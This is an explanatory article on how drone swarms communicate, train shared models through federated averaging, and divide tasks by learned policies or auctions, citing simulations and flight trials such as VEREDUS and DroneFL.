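# Distributed and federated learning in drone swarms: coordination, communication limits and security

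## How a drone swarm communicates and learns

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate to carry out a task, with little or no human steering of individual drones. The drones exchange messages by radio, and many rely on machine learning, using models trained on examples to detect smoke in a camera image or choose the next turn. Drones that fly together can also train such models together, because each one sees things the others miss. The usual method is federated learning, in which each participant learns from its own data and shares only changes to the model, and one machine combines those changes. Engineers disagree about whether a swarm should do this in the air at all, and about which machine should combine the changes. Much of the dispute is about radio capacity, because drones that learn from one another in flight must share what they learn over the same links they use to avoid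 collisions.

### Swarms and their civilian jobs

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, counts groups of three to thousands of drones as swarms. How a swarm is controlled matters more than its size. An operator can program every flight path in advance, as companies do for aerial light shows. A ground station (the computer and radio that supervise the swarm) or a single control drone can direct all the drones. The drones can also decide among themselves using information they share. *A Survey on UxV Swarms and the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Dimos, Skoutas and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm more strictly, as vehicles that synchronise, continuously exchange information and operate as one unit. A light show hardly qualifies under that definition because its drones follow preprogrammed paths.

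Compared with a single drone, a swarm can do several tasks at once and keep working when one drone fails. *Innovation From Above* (2026), a research note from Fraunhofer IIS, a German institute for integrated circuits, lists monitoring large construction sites, inspecting offshore wind farms and searching for disaster survivors; drones in formation could also build a three-dimensional map. GAO adds that a swarm could survey farm fields for disease outbreaks. In *Aerial Monitoring with Drones*, Sende, Raffelsberger and Bettstetter (2025) tested drones and ground vehicles that autonomously monitor freight containers at a terminal.

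In June 2026 XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, brought the finalists of its wildfire competition to Nenana in rural Alaska for two weeks to detect, locate and suppress new fires without human intervention. According to the University of Sheffield, a partner in the finalist team AURA Foresight, the team covers large areas with distributed sensors and with robot swarms that look for fire by computer vision. In September Attwood (2026) reported in *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* that a swarm from robotics researchers at the University of Bristol, another partner, had won 500,000 dollars in the competition. Three years earlier GAO had judged most uses of swarms to be relatively simple and had said that tracking many drones in uncontrolled surroundings was a significant challenge.

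### Star, leader and mesh

In the simplest radio layout, a star, every drone links only to a central point, which is a ground station or, for many civilian swarms, a mobile phone mast. This is simple and efficient for small operations, according to *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025), a survey of drone communications. The central computer can plan for all drones at once, and the drones need no network among themselves. But every drone has to stay within range of the station, and if the station fails, the whole swarm loses contact. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), another survey (a UAV, or uncrewed aerial vehicle, is a drone), lists the same weaknesses. For example, a search swarm that relied on a phone mast could no longer cooperate if an earthquake had knocked the mast over.

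A drone's communication range depends on its radio. *Robust Distributed Cooperative Path-Following and Local Replanning for Multi-UAVs* (2026) gives typical line-of-sight ranges of about 5 to 20 km for industrial radios at 433 MHz and 1 to 5 km at 2.4 GHz. In its model, the paper also assumes that limits on the weight of radio equipment restrict swarms to simple layouts, either a star or a chain in which each drone has a link only to the next.

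One of the drones can also act as the swarm's centre. In a leader-and-followers formation, one drone flies a course and the others position themselves relative to it, so the formation depends on the leader instead of the mast. *Predictive Wireless Based Status Update for Communication-Agnostic Sampling* (2021) simulates a ten-drone formation in which each follower tries to hold a set distance from the leader in all three dimensions. Because the drones fly close together, their status reports have to be precise and fast.

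In a mesh network, drones pass messages on for one another without a fixed base station. Papers often call a mesh of drones a flying ad hoc network (FANET). Fraunhofer IIS is developing one that can run over Bluetooth, for small, light drones. Each drone sends out a short signal every few seconds to announce its presence, and keeps a table of the drones it has detected. A message from drone one to drone seven goes to drone two, then drone three, and so on until it arrives. No drone needs a complete map of the network. The researchers have shown the method in simulation and expect to present a prototype in 2027.

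In the German project VEREDUS, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) and several companies developed radios and antennas that link drones without ground infrastructure. DLR's *Successful Flight Tests of Drone-to-Drone Radio Communication* (2024) describes the intended network, in which each drone shares its position with all the others to avoid collisions. An operator could reach a distant drone through the drones in between, even if some of them drop out. The flights that DLR reported in September 2024 used only two airborne units and a ground station. The airborne units flew set patterns to measure range and the effect of direction, and did not yet relay messages across several drones.

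The demonstration flights took place on 29 and 30 October 2024. Four drones and a ground station exchanged position updates, according to TUHH's *Presentations at 2025 IEEE VNC* (2025). *VEREDUS* (2025), the final report by MediaMobil, which wrote much of the software, records that drones forwarded messages for one another and accepted commands only from their own operator. The main radio, which uses a standard for direct links between vehicles called C-V2X, reached more than 2 km, well beyond its specification. A second radio at 868 MHz was reliable in the laboratory but not in flight, partly because the partners' own control or telemetry links interfered with it. The satellite terminal meant as a backup was away for repair, so the team simulated it.

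A four-drone mesh is small, and position messages contain little data. MediaMobil lists sending larger data, such as images, as future work. Lakeside Labs' *Successful drone test flights for 6G-SKY* describes an Austrian trial that came closer to this, in which a mesh connected three camera drones to one another and to ground stations during an image-analysis exercise.

### What the links carry

Drones in a swarm stay apart by exchanging short, frequent control messages that go out of date within seconds. *Resilient UAVs Location Sharing Service Based on Information Freshness and Opportunistic Deliveries* (2024) simulates 40 drones surveying a disaster area of 1.5 by 1.5 km at 20 metres per second. They share their positions every 1.5 seconds over Wi-Fi with a range of about 115 m. Two drones flying straight at each other would meet less than three seconds after coming into range. That leaves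 time for one position report from each, perhaps two, so a single lost message can leave them no time to avoid a collision. If the drones were spread evenly over the area, they would be about 240 m apart, roughly twice the radio range, so many of them would have no neighbour to report to at any given moment.

Task messages cover which drone searches which sector, which has found something and which has to turn back to recharge. They can usually wait a little longer. In *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026), each drone runs its own small language model and observes only part of the mission. It sends relevant information to nearby drones, which can pass it on over several hops. The design does not assume that any drone has a complete or up-to-date view of the swarm, or that the same drones stay in contact.

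Learning traffic consists of the updates that drones send and the combined model they receive back. An update contains a drone's model parameters, or the changes to them, after it trains on its own data. Updates are far larger than position reports, but a late one does not endanger any drone.

*Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (2026) presents a design for reconnecting a swarm that has lost some of its drones. The drones use short-range links to each other and a long-range, low-rate channel to the ground station. The low-rate channel carries both state messages and model updates, so sending one delays the other. Ranking messages partly solves this problem. The VEREDUS software, for example, sorts messages into classes and places them in a priority queue so that urgent ones go first. In a swarm that also trains in flight, model updates would presumably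 be sent last.

### Federated averaging, step by step

The standard recipe for combining updates comes from mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train Google's models on people's photos and typed text without collecting either in a data centre. They called the approach federated learning and the algorithm federated averaging. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Machine Learning for UAV Swarms*, carry it over to drones and give one of the drones the job of aggregator, the machine that combines the updates. A ground station or the head of a cluster of drones can do the same job. Training proceeds in rounds:

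1. The aggregator sends the current shared model to the drones that take part in the round. McMahan and colleagues pick a random fraction of the participants each time, because beyond a certain number extra ones add little.
2. Each drone trains that model on its own data. It takes a small batch of samples, measures the model's error on them, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch, often for several passes through the data.
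3. Each drone sends back its new parameters. The images stay on board.
4. The aggregator averages the parameters, giving each drone a weight in proportion to its number of samples. The result is the shared model for the next round.

Step 4 is the formula

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where *K* is the number of drones, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ the parameters that drone *k* returns in round *t*, $n_k$ the number of samples it trained on, and *n* the total over all drones.

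Most of the reduction in communication comes from step 2. If the drones communicated after every parameter update, they would need very many rounds. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with that one-step method by letting each participant do more training between exchanges.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full set of digits than either network alone. This is why every round of federated learning begins with sending out a common model.

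Suppose three drones watch for fire, one over a lake, one over a town and one over a forest. Their shared model has two parameters, which start the round at 2.0 and 5.0. By comparison, even a small digit-recognition model tested by McMahan and colleagues had 1.66 million parameters, and updates of that size are a burden on the radio.

| Drone | Samples | Weight | Returned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
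| Lake | 100 | 0.1 | 4.0 and 5.0 |
| Town | 300 | 0.3 | 2.0 and 6.0 |
| Forest | 600 | 0.6 | 1.0 and 4.0 |

The new first parameter is 0.1 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.6. The second is 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 6.0 + 0.6 × 4.0 = 4.7. Both have gone down because the forest drone, which holds more than half of the data, has the lowest values. Weighting each drone equally would have given about 2.3 and 5.0.

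If the forest drone's update fails to arrive, the aggregator should divide by the 400 samples behind the updates it did receive, so the lake drone's weight becomes 0.25 and the town drone's 0.75. The new parameters are 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 2.5 and 0.25 × 5.0 + 0.75 × 6.0 = 5.75. Both are higher than at the starting point, whereas both fell when all three updates arrived. If the lake drone's update had been lost instead, the result would have been about 1.3 and 4.7, close to the full average. The number of lost updates is therefore a poor guide to their effect unless it is also known which drones sent them.

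If the aggregator kept dividing by 1,000, it would get 1.0 and 2.3, and the second value is less than half of what either remaining drone returned. This error does less damage if the drones send changes to the parameters instead of the parameters themselves. Dividing by 1,000 then gives 2.2 and 5.3, a shorter step in the same direction as the correct one.

The formula uses every drone's parameters and sample count without checking them, so the shared model is vulnerable to poisoning, which is corruption through false training data or false updates.

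### Uneven data

The three drones returned different numbers because they flew over different ground. The forest drone has recorded a lot of canopy and an occasional grey plume from a fire. The town drone has recorded plumes every day, nearly all from chimneys. The lake drone has recorded mist and no fires. If each drone trained only on its own data, the forest drone would learn that grey plumes are a sign of fire, the town drone that they usually aren't, and the lake drone that they never are. A useful model needs to learn from all three drones' data.

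This is uneven data, in which drones see different kinds of things in different proportions. The papers call it non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues define it through the error that training tries to reduce. If all 1,000 images were shuffled and dealt out at random, the average error on one drone's share would be a fair estimate of the error on the whole collection, and a step that helped one drone would tend to help the rest. With uneven data, one drone's error can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the error on the whole collection. McMahan and colleagues use "unbalanced data" for a separate problem, in which drones hold different numbers of samples, such as 100 and 600. The weights in the formula account only for this difference in numbers.

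Uneven data also limits how long drones can usefully train locally. The longer each drone trains on data from its own area, the more closely its parameters fit that area, and the more the drones' parameters differ when they are averaged.

The evidence is mixed on how much uneven data harms federated learning. McMahan and colleagues found their algorithm robust to it across five kinds of model and four datasets. Ding and colleagues consider it one of the main drawbacks of federated learning, because the drones' models learn inconsistent features, and they suggest using personalised models. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, every participant kept a fixed dataset, whereas a drone's data may change within hours as it moves from forest to town. A participant's availability can also depend on the kind of data it holds, a complication that McMahan and colleagues set aside but that swarms are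 likely to meet. Their example was speakers of American and British English, who plug in their phones at different hours. In a swarm, if radio reception is worst over the forest, updates from the drone there will repeatedly go missing.

### Policies, and when a swarm learns

A drone has to act as well as recognise things such as fires. To do so it needs a policy, a trained model that maps its observations to its next action. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning. A real or simulated drone tries an action, then receives a new observation and a reward, such as a point for each newly searched patch of ground or a large deduction for a collision. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole flight, including those whose benefits come only later. Treating the swarm as a single learner soon becomes unmanageable, because with five possible moves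 each, three drones have 125 joint moves and ten have almost ten million. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead trains several policies together, with rewards for the group's result.

Where this training happens strongly affects how much the drones must communicate. Ding and colleagues warn that if every drone trains alone, the learning may never settle, because no drone takes account of the others. A central controller that collects all observations and makes all decisions has the best information, but the constant exchange makes it too slow to steer the drones in real time. A common compromise is for a central controller to train the policies with full information, after which each drone acts on its own observations.

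That training can finish before take-off, so that the drones' links carry only control and task messages in flight. Drones can also keep training during flight on what they observe, though each round adds updates to the traffic. This can let a swarm adapt to a place nobody prepared it for, such as a lake whose morning mist looks like smoke. Federated averaging can be used for policies as well as fire detectors, since both are sets of parameters. *Distributed Machine Learning for Autonomous Agent Swarm* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also presents learning without a central pool of data as promising, and lists the obstacles: moving vehicles, unreliable links, harsh conditions, mixed hardware and tight resource limits.

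## The case for training before flight

A swarm that finishes learning before take-off needs no radio capacity for model updates. Engineers who prefer this approach train all the policies together on the ground, usually in simulation, then copy them onto the drones and fly them unchanged.

Advocates of training before flight mainly cite computing power. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* that a policy may need millions of trial interactions. Crashes in a simulator damage no drones. Hickling, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs*, describe a week-long training run on a workstation for the policy that steers their indoor search-and-rescue drones. The run produced 260 versions good enough to test further. The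 team tested all of them in simulation, put the best 34 through a harder course and chose one, which reached 304 of 320 goals with two crashes in 20 runs. A swarm that updated its policy in the air would have little chance to compare versions before flying with one.

Running a trained policy takes far less computing than training it. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), small quadrotors carry a load together on cables, and each computes its own motor commands 250 times a second on its onboard microcontroller.

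Training on the ground also removes one way to attack the swarm. If no drone accepts model updates in flight, an attacker cannot corrupt the shared model by sending a false update during a mission. The protection is partial, because the drones still exchange position and task messages, and anyone who tampered with the simulator or the finished policy on the ground could compromise the whole swarm at once.

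### The decision process

The standard model of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each drone chooses its own actions, and partially observable because no drone sees the whole situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines the process as a list of nine items:

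| Symbol | Meaning | For drones that watch for fire |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | The set of drones | The lake, town and forest drones |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | All possible states, meaning complete true situations | Every drone's position and battery level, and every fire |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | The actions open to drone *i* | Fly in one of four directions, or hover |
| $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the present state and all the drones' actions | How wind shifts the drones and spreads the fire |
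| $R$ | The reward to the whole team for its actions in a state | Points for finding a fire, a deduction for a collision |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | What drone *i* can observe | Its own position and camera image |
| $O$ | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the actions | The chance that mist hides a plume |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | The number of steps | The length of the flight |
| $\gamma$ | A discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third |

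A solution is a set of policies, one per drone. Drone *i*'s policy $\pi_i$ maps its history $h_i$, the record of what it has observed and done so far, to its next action. The best set of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step *t*. History matters because one observation can mislead. A grey plume that has stood in the same place all morning is probably a chimney, but a drone that reacts only to its latest image cannot know that. Amato warns that policies of this kind can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

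The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of moves and drones. Take a drone that has two possible moves, receives one of two observations after each move, and moves three times. It can face seven situations (one at the start, two after the first move and four after the second), which allows 2⁷ = 128 different policies. Three such drones have about 2.1 million combinations. With ten moves, the number of policies for a single drone has 308 digits. That is too many to search, so engineers train neural networks to find a good solution instead of the best one. The problem would be much easier if every drone could see the full state, because the team could follow a single plan, with each drone carrying out its part.

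### A shared evaluator

Centralised training with decentralised execution uses the full state, which is available in a simulator, to train drones that will have to act without it in flight. Amato says the term has no formal definition and applies it to any training that uses information or coordination unavailable in flight.

In the common version, each drone has a policy and the team has one shared evaluator, which the papers call a critic. The critic is a second neural network that estimates how much reward the team can still expect. Training repeats four steps:

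1. Each simulated drone chooses an action from its own observations.
2. The simulator moves everything forward one step and returns a single reward for the team.
3. The critic, whose inputs cover all the drones' observations and actions, estimates the value of what they did. Training moves that estimate closer to $r + \gamma Q'$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
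4. Each policy shifts towards the actions that the critic rates more highly.

The critic helps the drones learn from a shared reward. If the lake drone hovers while the forest drone finds a fire, the whole team receives points, so hovering appears to have earned the reward in the lake drone's own record. The critic also receives the forest drone's position and action, so it can learn that the hovering contributed nothing. Other methods achieve something similar by training a value estimate for each drone and combining these into an estimate for the team.

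The engineers discard the critic after training, and each drone then acts on its own observations. The drones can still communicate in flight. The relay drones in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) have no central coordinator in flight, but they exchange messages before each action. The drones in *CrazyMARL* send each other nothing and get their teammates' positions from a motion-capture system. Outdoors, they would need another source of those positions.

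### How learned policies divide the work

Lamenza and colleagues apply the method to collecting data from ground sensors in remote areas without network coverage. A sensor sends its readings automatically when a drone comes within 20 m horizontally. Each drone's policy takes in the relative positions of up to seven other drones and the 12 nearest sensors still waiting to send data, and it outputs only a direction and a speed.

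The drones learn to divide the work from the reward, since those outputs don't assign sensors to drones. The team earns 10 points for each newly collected sensor. In any step without a collection, it loses a fraction of a point equal to the share of sensors still waiting, so with three of 12 left it loses 0.25 per step. Two drones that fly to the same sensor earn no more than one would, while the penalty continues, so training favours policies that spread the drones out.

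Conventional networks have a fixed number of inputs, which ties a policy to one team size. Lamenza and colleagues used a network that accepts a varying number of drones and sensors and masks out any that are absent. They trained it on teams of different sizes, choosing small teams more often because large teams produce more experience per step. The policy worked for every team size they tested and finished missions faster on average than a conventional network. It also remained effective when drones failed permanently mid-mission. They trained and tested the policy only in simulation, with reliable communication and drones that could change speed and direction instantly.

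Other learned policies choose tasks explicitly. *MAGNNET* (Ratnabala, Fedoseev and colleagues, 2025) simulates a mixed team of drones and ground robots in which each vehicle requests one of the tasks on offer or declines. The table compares the team's total travel time with the optimum, which a central computer calculates, and with the result of a simple greedy method.

| Vehicles | Central optimum | MAGNNET | Greedy | Tasks that MAGNNET gave to exactly one vehicle |
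|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 100% |
| 12 | 131.9 | 134.7 | 140.5 | 90% |
| 20 | 254.3 | 321.5 | 383.2 | 80% |

Ratnabala and colleagues report an average gap of 7.49% from the optimum. Almost all of it comes from the largest team, where the gap is 26%, so the average is of little use for predicting how the method would do with a big swarm. When several vehicles request the same task, the simulator gives it to the one with the lowest cost. Real drones would have to settle such conflicts among themselves by comparing costs, which is very close to an auction.

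### Assignment by auction

An auction requires no training. Each drone calculates a bid for each task, usually from its distance, and the highest bid wins. Suppose drone A is 200 m from one sensor and 300 m from another, and drone B is 250 m from the first and 700 m from the second. Both bid for the first sensor, A wins because it is closer, and B has to take the second. Together they fly 900 m. If A had taken the second sensor and B the first, they would have flown 550 m.

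The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets each drone bid for a sequence of tasks. The drones pass on the highest bids they know of until they agree on the winners. A drone that loses one task also gives up all the later ones in its sequence, because it valued them as part of a route that no longer exists. According to *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), the drones reach a conflict-free division of tasks as long as the network stays connected, even if they started with different information about the situation.

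Lost messages can break this agreement. If B never receives A's bid, both drones fly to the first sensor. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots that had to divide ten targets before setting off. An asynchronous version of the bundle auction reached a stable, conflict-free division in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in only 9 of 100 when half the messages were lost. Even with perfect links, the auction's median computing time rose from 87 milliseconds for ten targets to more than five minutes for 50.

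The damage was smaller in full missions, where the robots could bid again as they moved. Over 24 conditions with imperfect links, the longest route any robot travelled averaged 26.9 steps with the bundle auction, compared with 24.5 with the best of the six methods.

A more serious problem for the case for learning is that two of the methods, neither of them learned, reached a stable division in every trial even when half of the messages were lost. In one of these, each robot solves the same assignment problem on its own from the same list of starting points and targets, so the robots have no bids to exchange. This works as long as every robot has the same list, which drones searching for something at an unknown location would not have.

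Hickling and colleagues compared a learned allocator with an auction on the layout of a search-and-rescue competition, which they won in 2024 with two real drones. The learned allocator, the auction and the greedy method all found the optimal routes, which totalled 24.60 m. The team acknowledges that the course was too small to show a difference between the methods. The allocator ran on a laptop on the ground and sent the drones their next destinations over Wi-Fi, because the competition's rules called for central assignment.

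Learning has a clearer advantage when links are poor and tasks keep changing. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, simulated surface vessels in storms that slowed them and interrupted their communications. Each vessel used a learned policy to choose its next task based on whatever information reached it, without waiting for orders. The vessels finished sooner than with any of the four alternatives tested, some of which relied on a central planner. Auctions still have the advantage of assigning each task to one owner. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey, describes a combination in which software on each drone calculates a bid from its energy, distance and sensors, and the auction protocol assigns the task.

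### From the simulator to real drones

The best flight evidence for training beforehand is in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They trained separate policies for different behaviours, froze them, and combined them with a small network that weights each one for the situation. Without retraining, the same controller flew on 29-gram indoor quadrotors and on larger ones in woodland with no satellite positioning. In an exploration test, eight drones covered 97.7% of the area within 50 seconds. When one drone in each of two subgroups failed partway through, the rest covered 98.2%, and when a whole subgroup dropped out, the other covered 91.1%.

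In simulations with 10 to 100 drones, the controller succeeded in roughly 96 to 100% of runs, while one rule-based controller's success rate fell below 10% in the hardest conditions. Zhou and colleagues trained their policies without a shared critic, so the results support training before flight but not centralised training in particular. The exploration test also provides limited evidence because a conventional planner set the goals while the learned policies handled the flying.

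Hickling and colleagues had more trouble moving from simulation to reality. Their simulated drone could stop and turn instantly, but the real one had momentum, so it overshot its targets and came too close to obstacles. They left the trained policy unchanged, but the drone flew safely only after they limited its vertical speed and added a hand-written rule that pushed it away from anything within 60 cm. Lamenza and colleagues' simulator simplifies movement in the same way, so their policy would probably need similar corrections.

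### What announced swarms disclose

Research teams explain how they trained their drones, but an announcement of a swarm meant for service can omit this. In January 2025 Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, presented a surveillance swarm for the country's armed forces. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters send footage to operators on the ground. The aerospace company Saab designed the command software with Swedish government agencies. A Saab spokesperson said that the drones carry different sensors and radios, and that one operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone.

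Saab describes how a person directs the swarm. Gosselin-Malo's report does not explain how the drones divide a task among themselves, how the developers trained the image analysis, or whether any model changes in flight. Saab's description would fit fixed rules, an auction or a learned policy. Gosselin-Malo also quotes the head of the Ukrainian defence-technology hub Brave1, who wrote that drone units wanted to move towards swarms during 2025. The quote does not explain how such swarms would coordinate.

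### Conditions absent from training

The main weakness of a fixed policy is that it can respond to new conditions only with what it learned from old ones. Lai (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Continual Federated Learning for Agentic Multi-UAV Edge Networks*, studies drones that serve as temporary mobile phone masts. The drones have to limit interference with one another over a city and extend their coverage to reach scattered users over the countryside. A policy that suits the countryside may cause interference and congestion in the city.

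Some conditions that seem new resemble those the policy was trained on. Lamenza and colleagues found no consistent benefit from including drone failures in training, probably because the surviving drones' inputs look like those of a smaller team, which training already covered. Zhou and colleagues similarly express distances relative to the spacing between drones, so that a more widely spaced swarm produces inputs like those seen in training. Engineers can cover many conditions by varying the simulation, but only those they think to include. For example, if nobody simulated mist over a lake, the policy may treat it as smoke on every flight.

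The usual way to handle changing conditions is to retrain between flights. Engineers add the drones' recordings to the training data, then train, test and load a new version before the next take-off. Lai objects that periodic retraining on the ground takes too much computing and time for drones that must adapt in real time. How much this matters depends on how quickly conditions change. Typical small swarm drones fly for about 30 minutes, according to Gosselin-Malo, so engineers have plenty of chances to load a new policy. But a training run as long as Hickling and colleagues' would take a week. Continuing from the existing policy should be quicker than starting again, though perhaps still too slow for a fire that changes direction during a single flight.

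Retraining on the ground makes it easier to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new conditions overwrites what a drone learned from earlier ones. A swarm that keeps learning in the air may adapt to the countryside but lose its skills in the city. A simple remedy is to keep mixing old recordings into the training, but Lai avoids this for drones because storing and sending so much raw data would strain their memory and radio links. A computer on the ground has far more storage and can copy the recordings directly from the drones after they land.

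## The case for federated learning through one aggregator

Retraining between flights requires collecting the swarm's recordings on one computer. Supporters of federated learning through one aggregator want to avoid this so the swarm can learn during a mission without transmitting its video.

### Why the recordings stay on board

Supporters usually argue first that federated learning reduces the amount of data sent. *Federated Learning in UAV-Assisted MEC Systems* (Cheriguene, Jaafar and Yanikomeroglu, 2025), a survey of drones that provide computing power to users on the ground, says that sending all data to a central server for training causes heavy traffic, long delays and security risks. Sending model updates instead should need far less capacity, but how much less depends on the model and the number of training rounds.

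In *Efficient UAV Swarm-Based Multi-Task Federated Learning with Dynamic Task Knowledge Sharing*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a swarm that trains a fire-detection network with 521,443 parameters. At four bytes each, one update is about 2.1 MB, and a drone sends about 209 MB over 100 rounds. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 640 pixels is 1.2 MB, so 209 MB is enough for 170 images, or 34 seconds of recording at five images a second. Compression might stretch that to several minutes. For a short flight, sending the video could therefore use less data than sending the updates. Federated learning clearly saves data when drones record for a long time or train only a small part of the model.

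The privacy argument for federated learning does not depend on the size of the updates. A drone over a town films gardens and number plates, and several organisations may each have recordings that they are not allowed to share. Federated learning lets them train a common model without exchanging the recordings. The protection is incomplete because an attacker may be able to learn something about the data from the updates, as *An efficient federated transfer learning approach for Multi-UAV systems* (2025) points out.

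Each drone can also benefit from what the others have seen. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026) tests this with a network that learns an object's three-dimensional shape from 100 photographs divided among four very small drones. When every drone had a similar mix of views, the shared model's pictures had about 15% less squared error than those of the best drone training alone (a difference of 0.7 decibels), and about 15% more than those of a model trained on all 100 photographs together. The drones could also reproduce parts of the object that they had not photographed themselves.

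### From haze to traffic

In *Federated Learning in the Sky*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2020) designed an early system of this kind to let agencies monitor air pollution together without pooling their photographs. They collected 5,298 images of haze over five Chinese cities with commercial camera drones. One of the nine drones served as the aggregator, and the other eight formed two swarms. Their network estimated pollution from six image features, including the blueness of the sky and the loss of contrast. It was a little less accurate than the same network trained on pooled images, but more accurate than three other models that were also trained on pooled images.

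Liu and colleagues justified the design with the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts the sharing of personal data. This reasoning would apply to drones that film people, but it is an odd justification for work on haze over Chinese cities. The 2023 survey *Federated Learning for 6G* describes another early design, in which a leading drone is the aggregator for its followers.

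Later teams took on more complicated scenes. Lu and Sun (2024), in *Development of Real-Time Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Urban Object Detection System*, trained a detector for cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. In their design, a few well-equipped drones train the model and pass it to cheaper ones, which only run it. The detector processed about 18 images a second on a real drone's small computer and was slightly less accurate than a centrally trained version. They did the training in simulation, dividing 6,471 existing aerial photographs among four simulated drones. The federated transfer learning system of 2025 reduces the drones' workload further by shifting much of the computing to the ground station.

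### How DroneFL works

*DroneFL* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains an even smaller part of the model on board. Its simulated drones follow farm vehicles through fields and orchards. Each drone flies at its own fixed height, watches the vehicles assigned to it and predicts where they will be a moment later.

A ready-made detector called YOLO processes the images and draws a box around each vehicle. Yu and colleagues freeze it, meaning that its parameters never change during the mission. A much smaller network takes the boxes from the last two seconds, together with the drone's own position and motion, and predicts the vehicles' next positions. The drones train only this predictor, so they can store boxes instead of images.

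Prediction is a convenient task to learn in flight because the drone can soon check its prediction against the vehicle's new position. Fire detection offers no such check, so somebody has to label the images. Outside a simulator, however, DroneFL's drones would have to learn from their own earlier estimates of where the vehicles were, so a mistaken estimate could become a training example.

A desktop computer within radio range of all the drones acts as the aggregator and starts a round of federated averaging every 100 seconds. Each drone trains the predictor with ten passes through its stored data. All the drones take part in every round because there are few of them.

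The desktop also steers the swarm. The drones continually send it their predictions, which it merges, giving less weight to drones whose predictions have been unreliable. It then calculates each drone's next movement and sends the commands back.

Yu and colleagues had two drones watch the same vehicle and found that differences in height were the main source of uneven data and mattered more than differences in horizontal position. When the drones flew at different heights, the error on one of them fluctuated during training. A simplified example shows why. Suppose one pixel covers 2 cm of ground from the lower drone and 6 cm from the higher one. A vehicle that crosses 50 pixels has moved 1 m in the first case and 3 m in the second. If each drone learns its own conversion and the aggregator averages them to 4 cm, both drones will wrongly predict 2 m.

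DroneFL therefore gives the network the drone's height *h* as an extra input. Inside the network, each channel of values *x* passes through a normalisation layer, which removes the channel's own mean *m* and spread *s* and substitutes new ones, $m_h$ and $s_h$, calculated from the height:

$$x' = m_h + s_h \cdot \frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad (m_h, s_h) = A h + b$$

Here $x'$ is the output, and the drones learn *A* and *b* along with the other parameters. Averaging works better because all the drones are learning the same rule for how height changes the picture. The system also measures horizontal positions from the drone's current location, so the coordinates of a particular field don't matter. On data collected beforehand, this design had 47% to 96% less prediction error than three standard federated methods, including plain federated averaging.

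### What DroneFL gained

For the full missions, Yu and colleagues first trained every system in a simulated crop field and then moved it to a simulated orchard. They compared DroneFL with a predictor that stayed fixed after the crop field, and with a large central model that received the drones' images. The table gives prediction error and tracking distance, which measures how far the drones were from their vehicles. Both are in square metres, and lower values are better.

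| Drones and vehicles | Error: fixed | Error: DroneFL | Error: central | Distance: fixed | Distance: DroneFL | Distance: central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 0.99 | 24.65 | 24.54 | 14.82 |
| 3 and 3, irregular movement | 12.94 | 2.17 | 24.52 | 54.10 | 52.60 | 62.99 |
| 4 and 6 | 14.50 | 4.14 | 67.94 | 58.44 | 55.76 | 142.12 |

Compared with the fixed predictor, DroneFL reduced prediction error by 6% to 83%, but tracking distance by only 0.4% to 4.6%. In the largest test, after taking square roots, the typical prediction error fell from about 3.8 m to 2.0 m, while the distance to the vehicles fell from about 7.6 m to 7.5 m. Tracking distance may have improved so little partly because a drone responsible for six vehicles cannot stay close to all of them.

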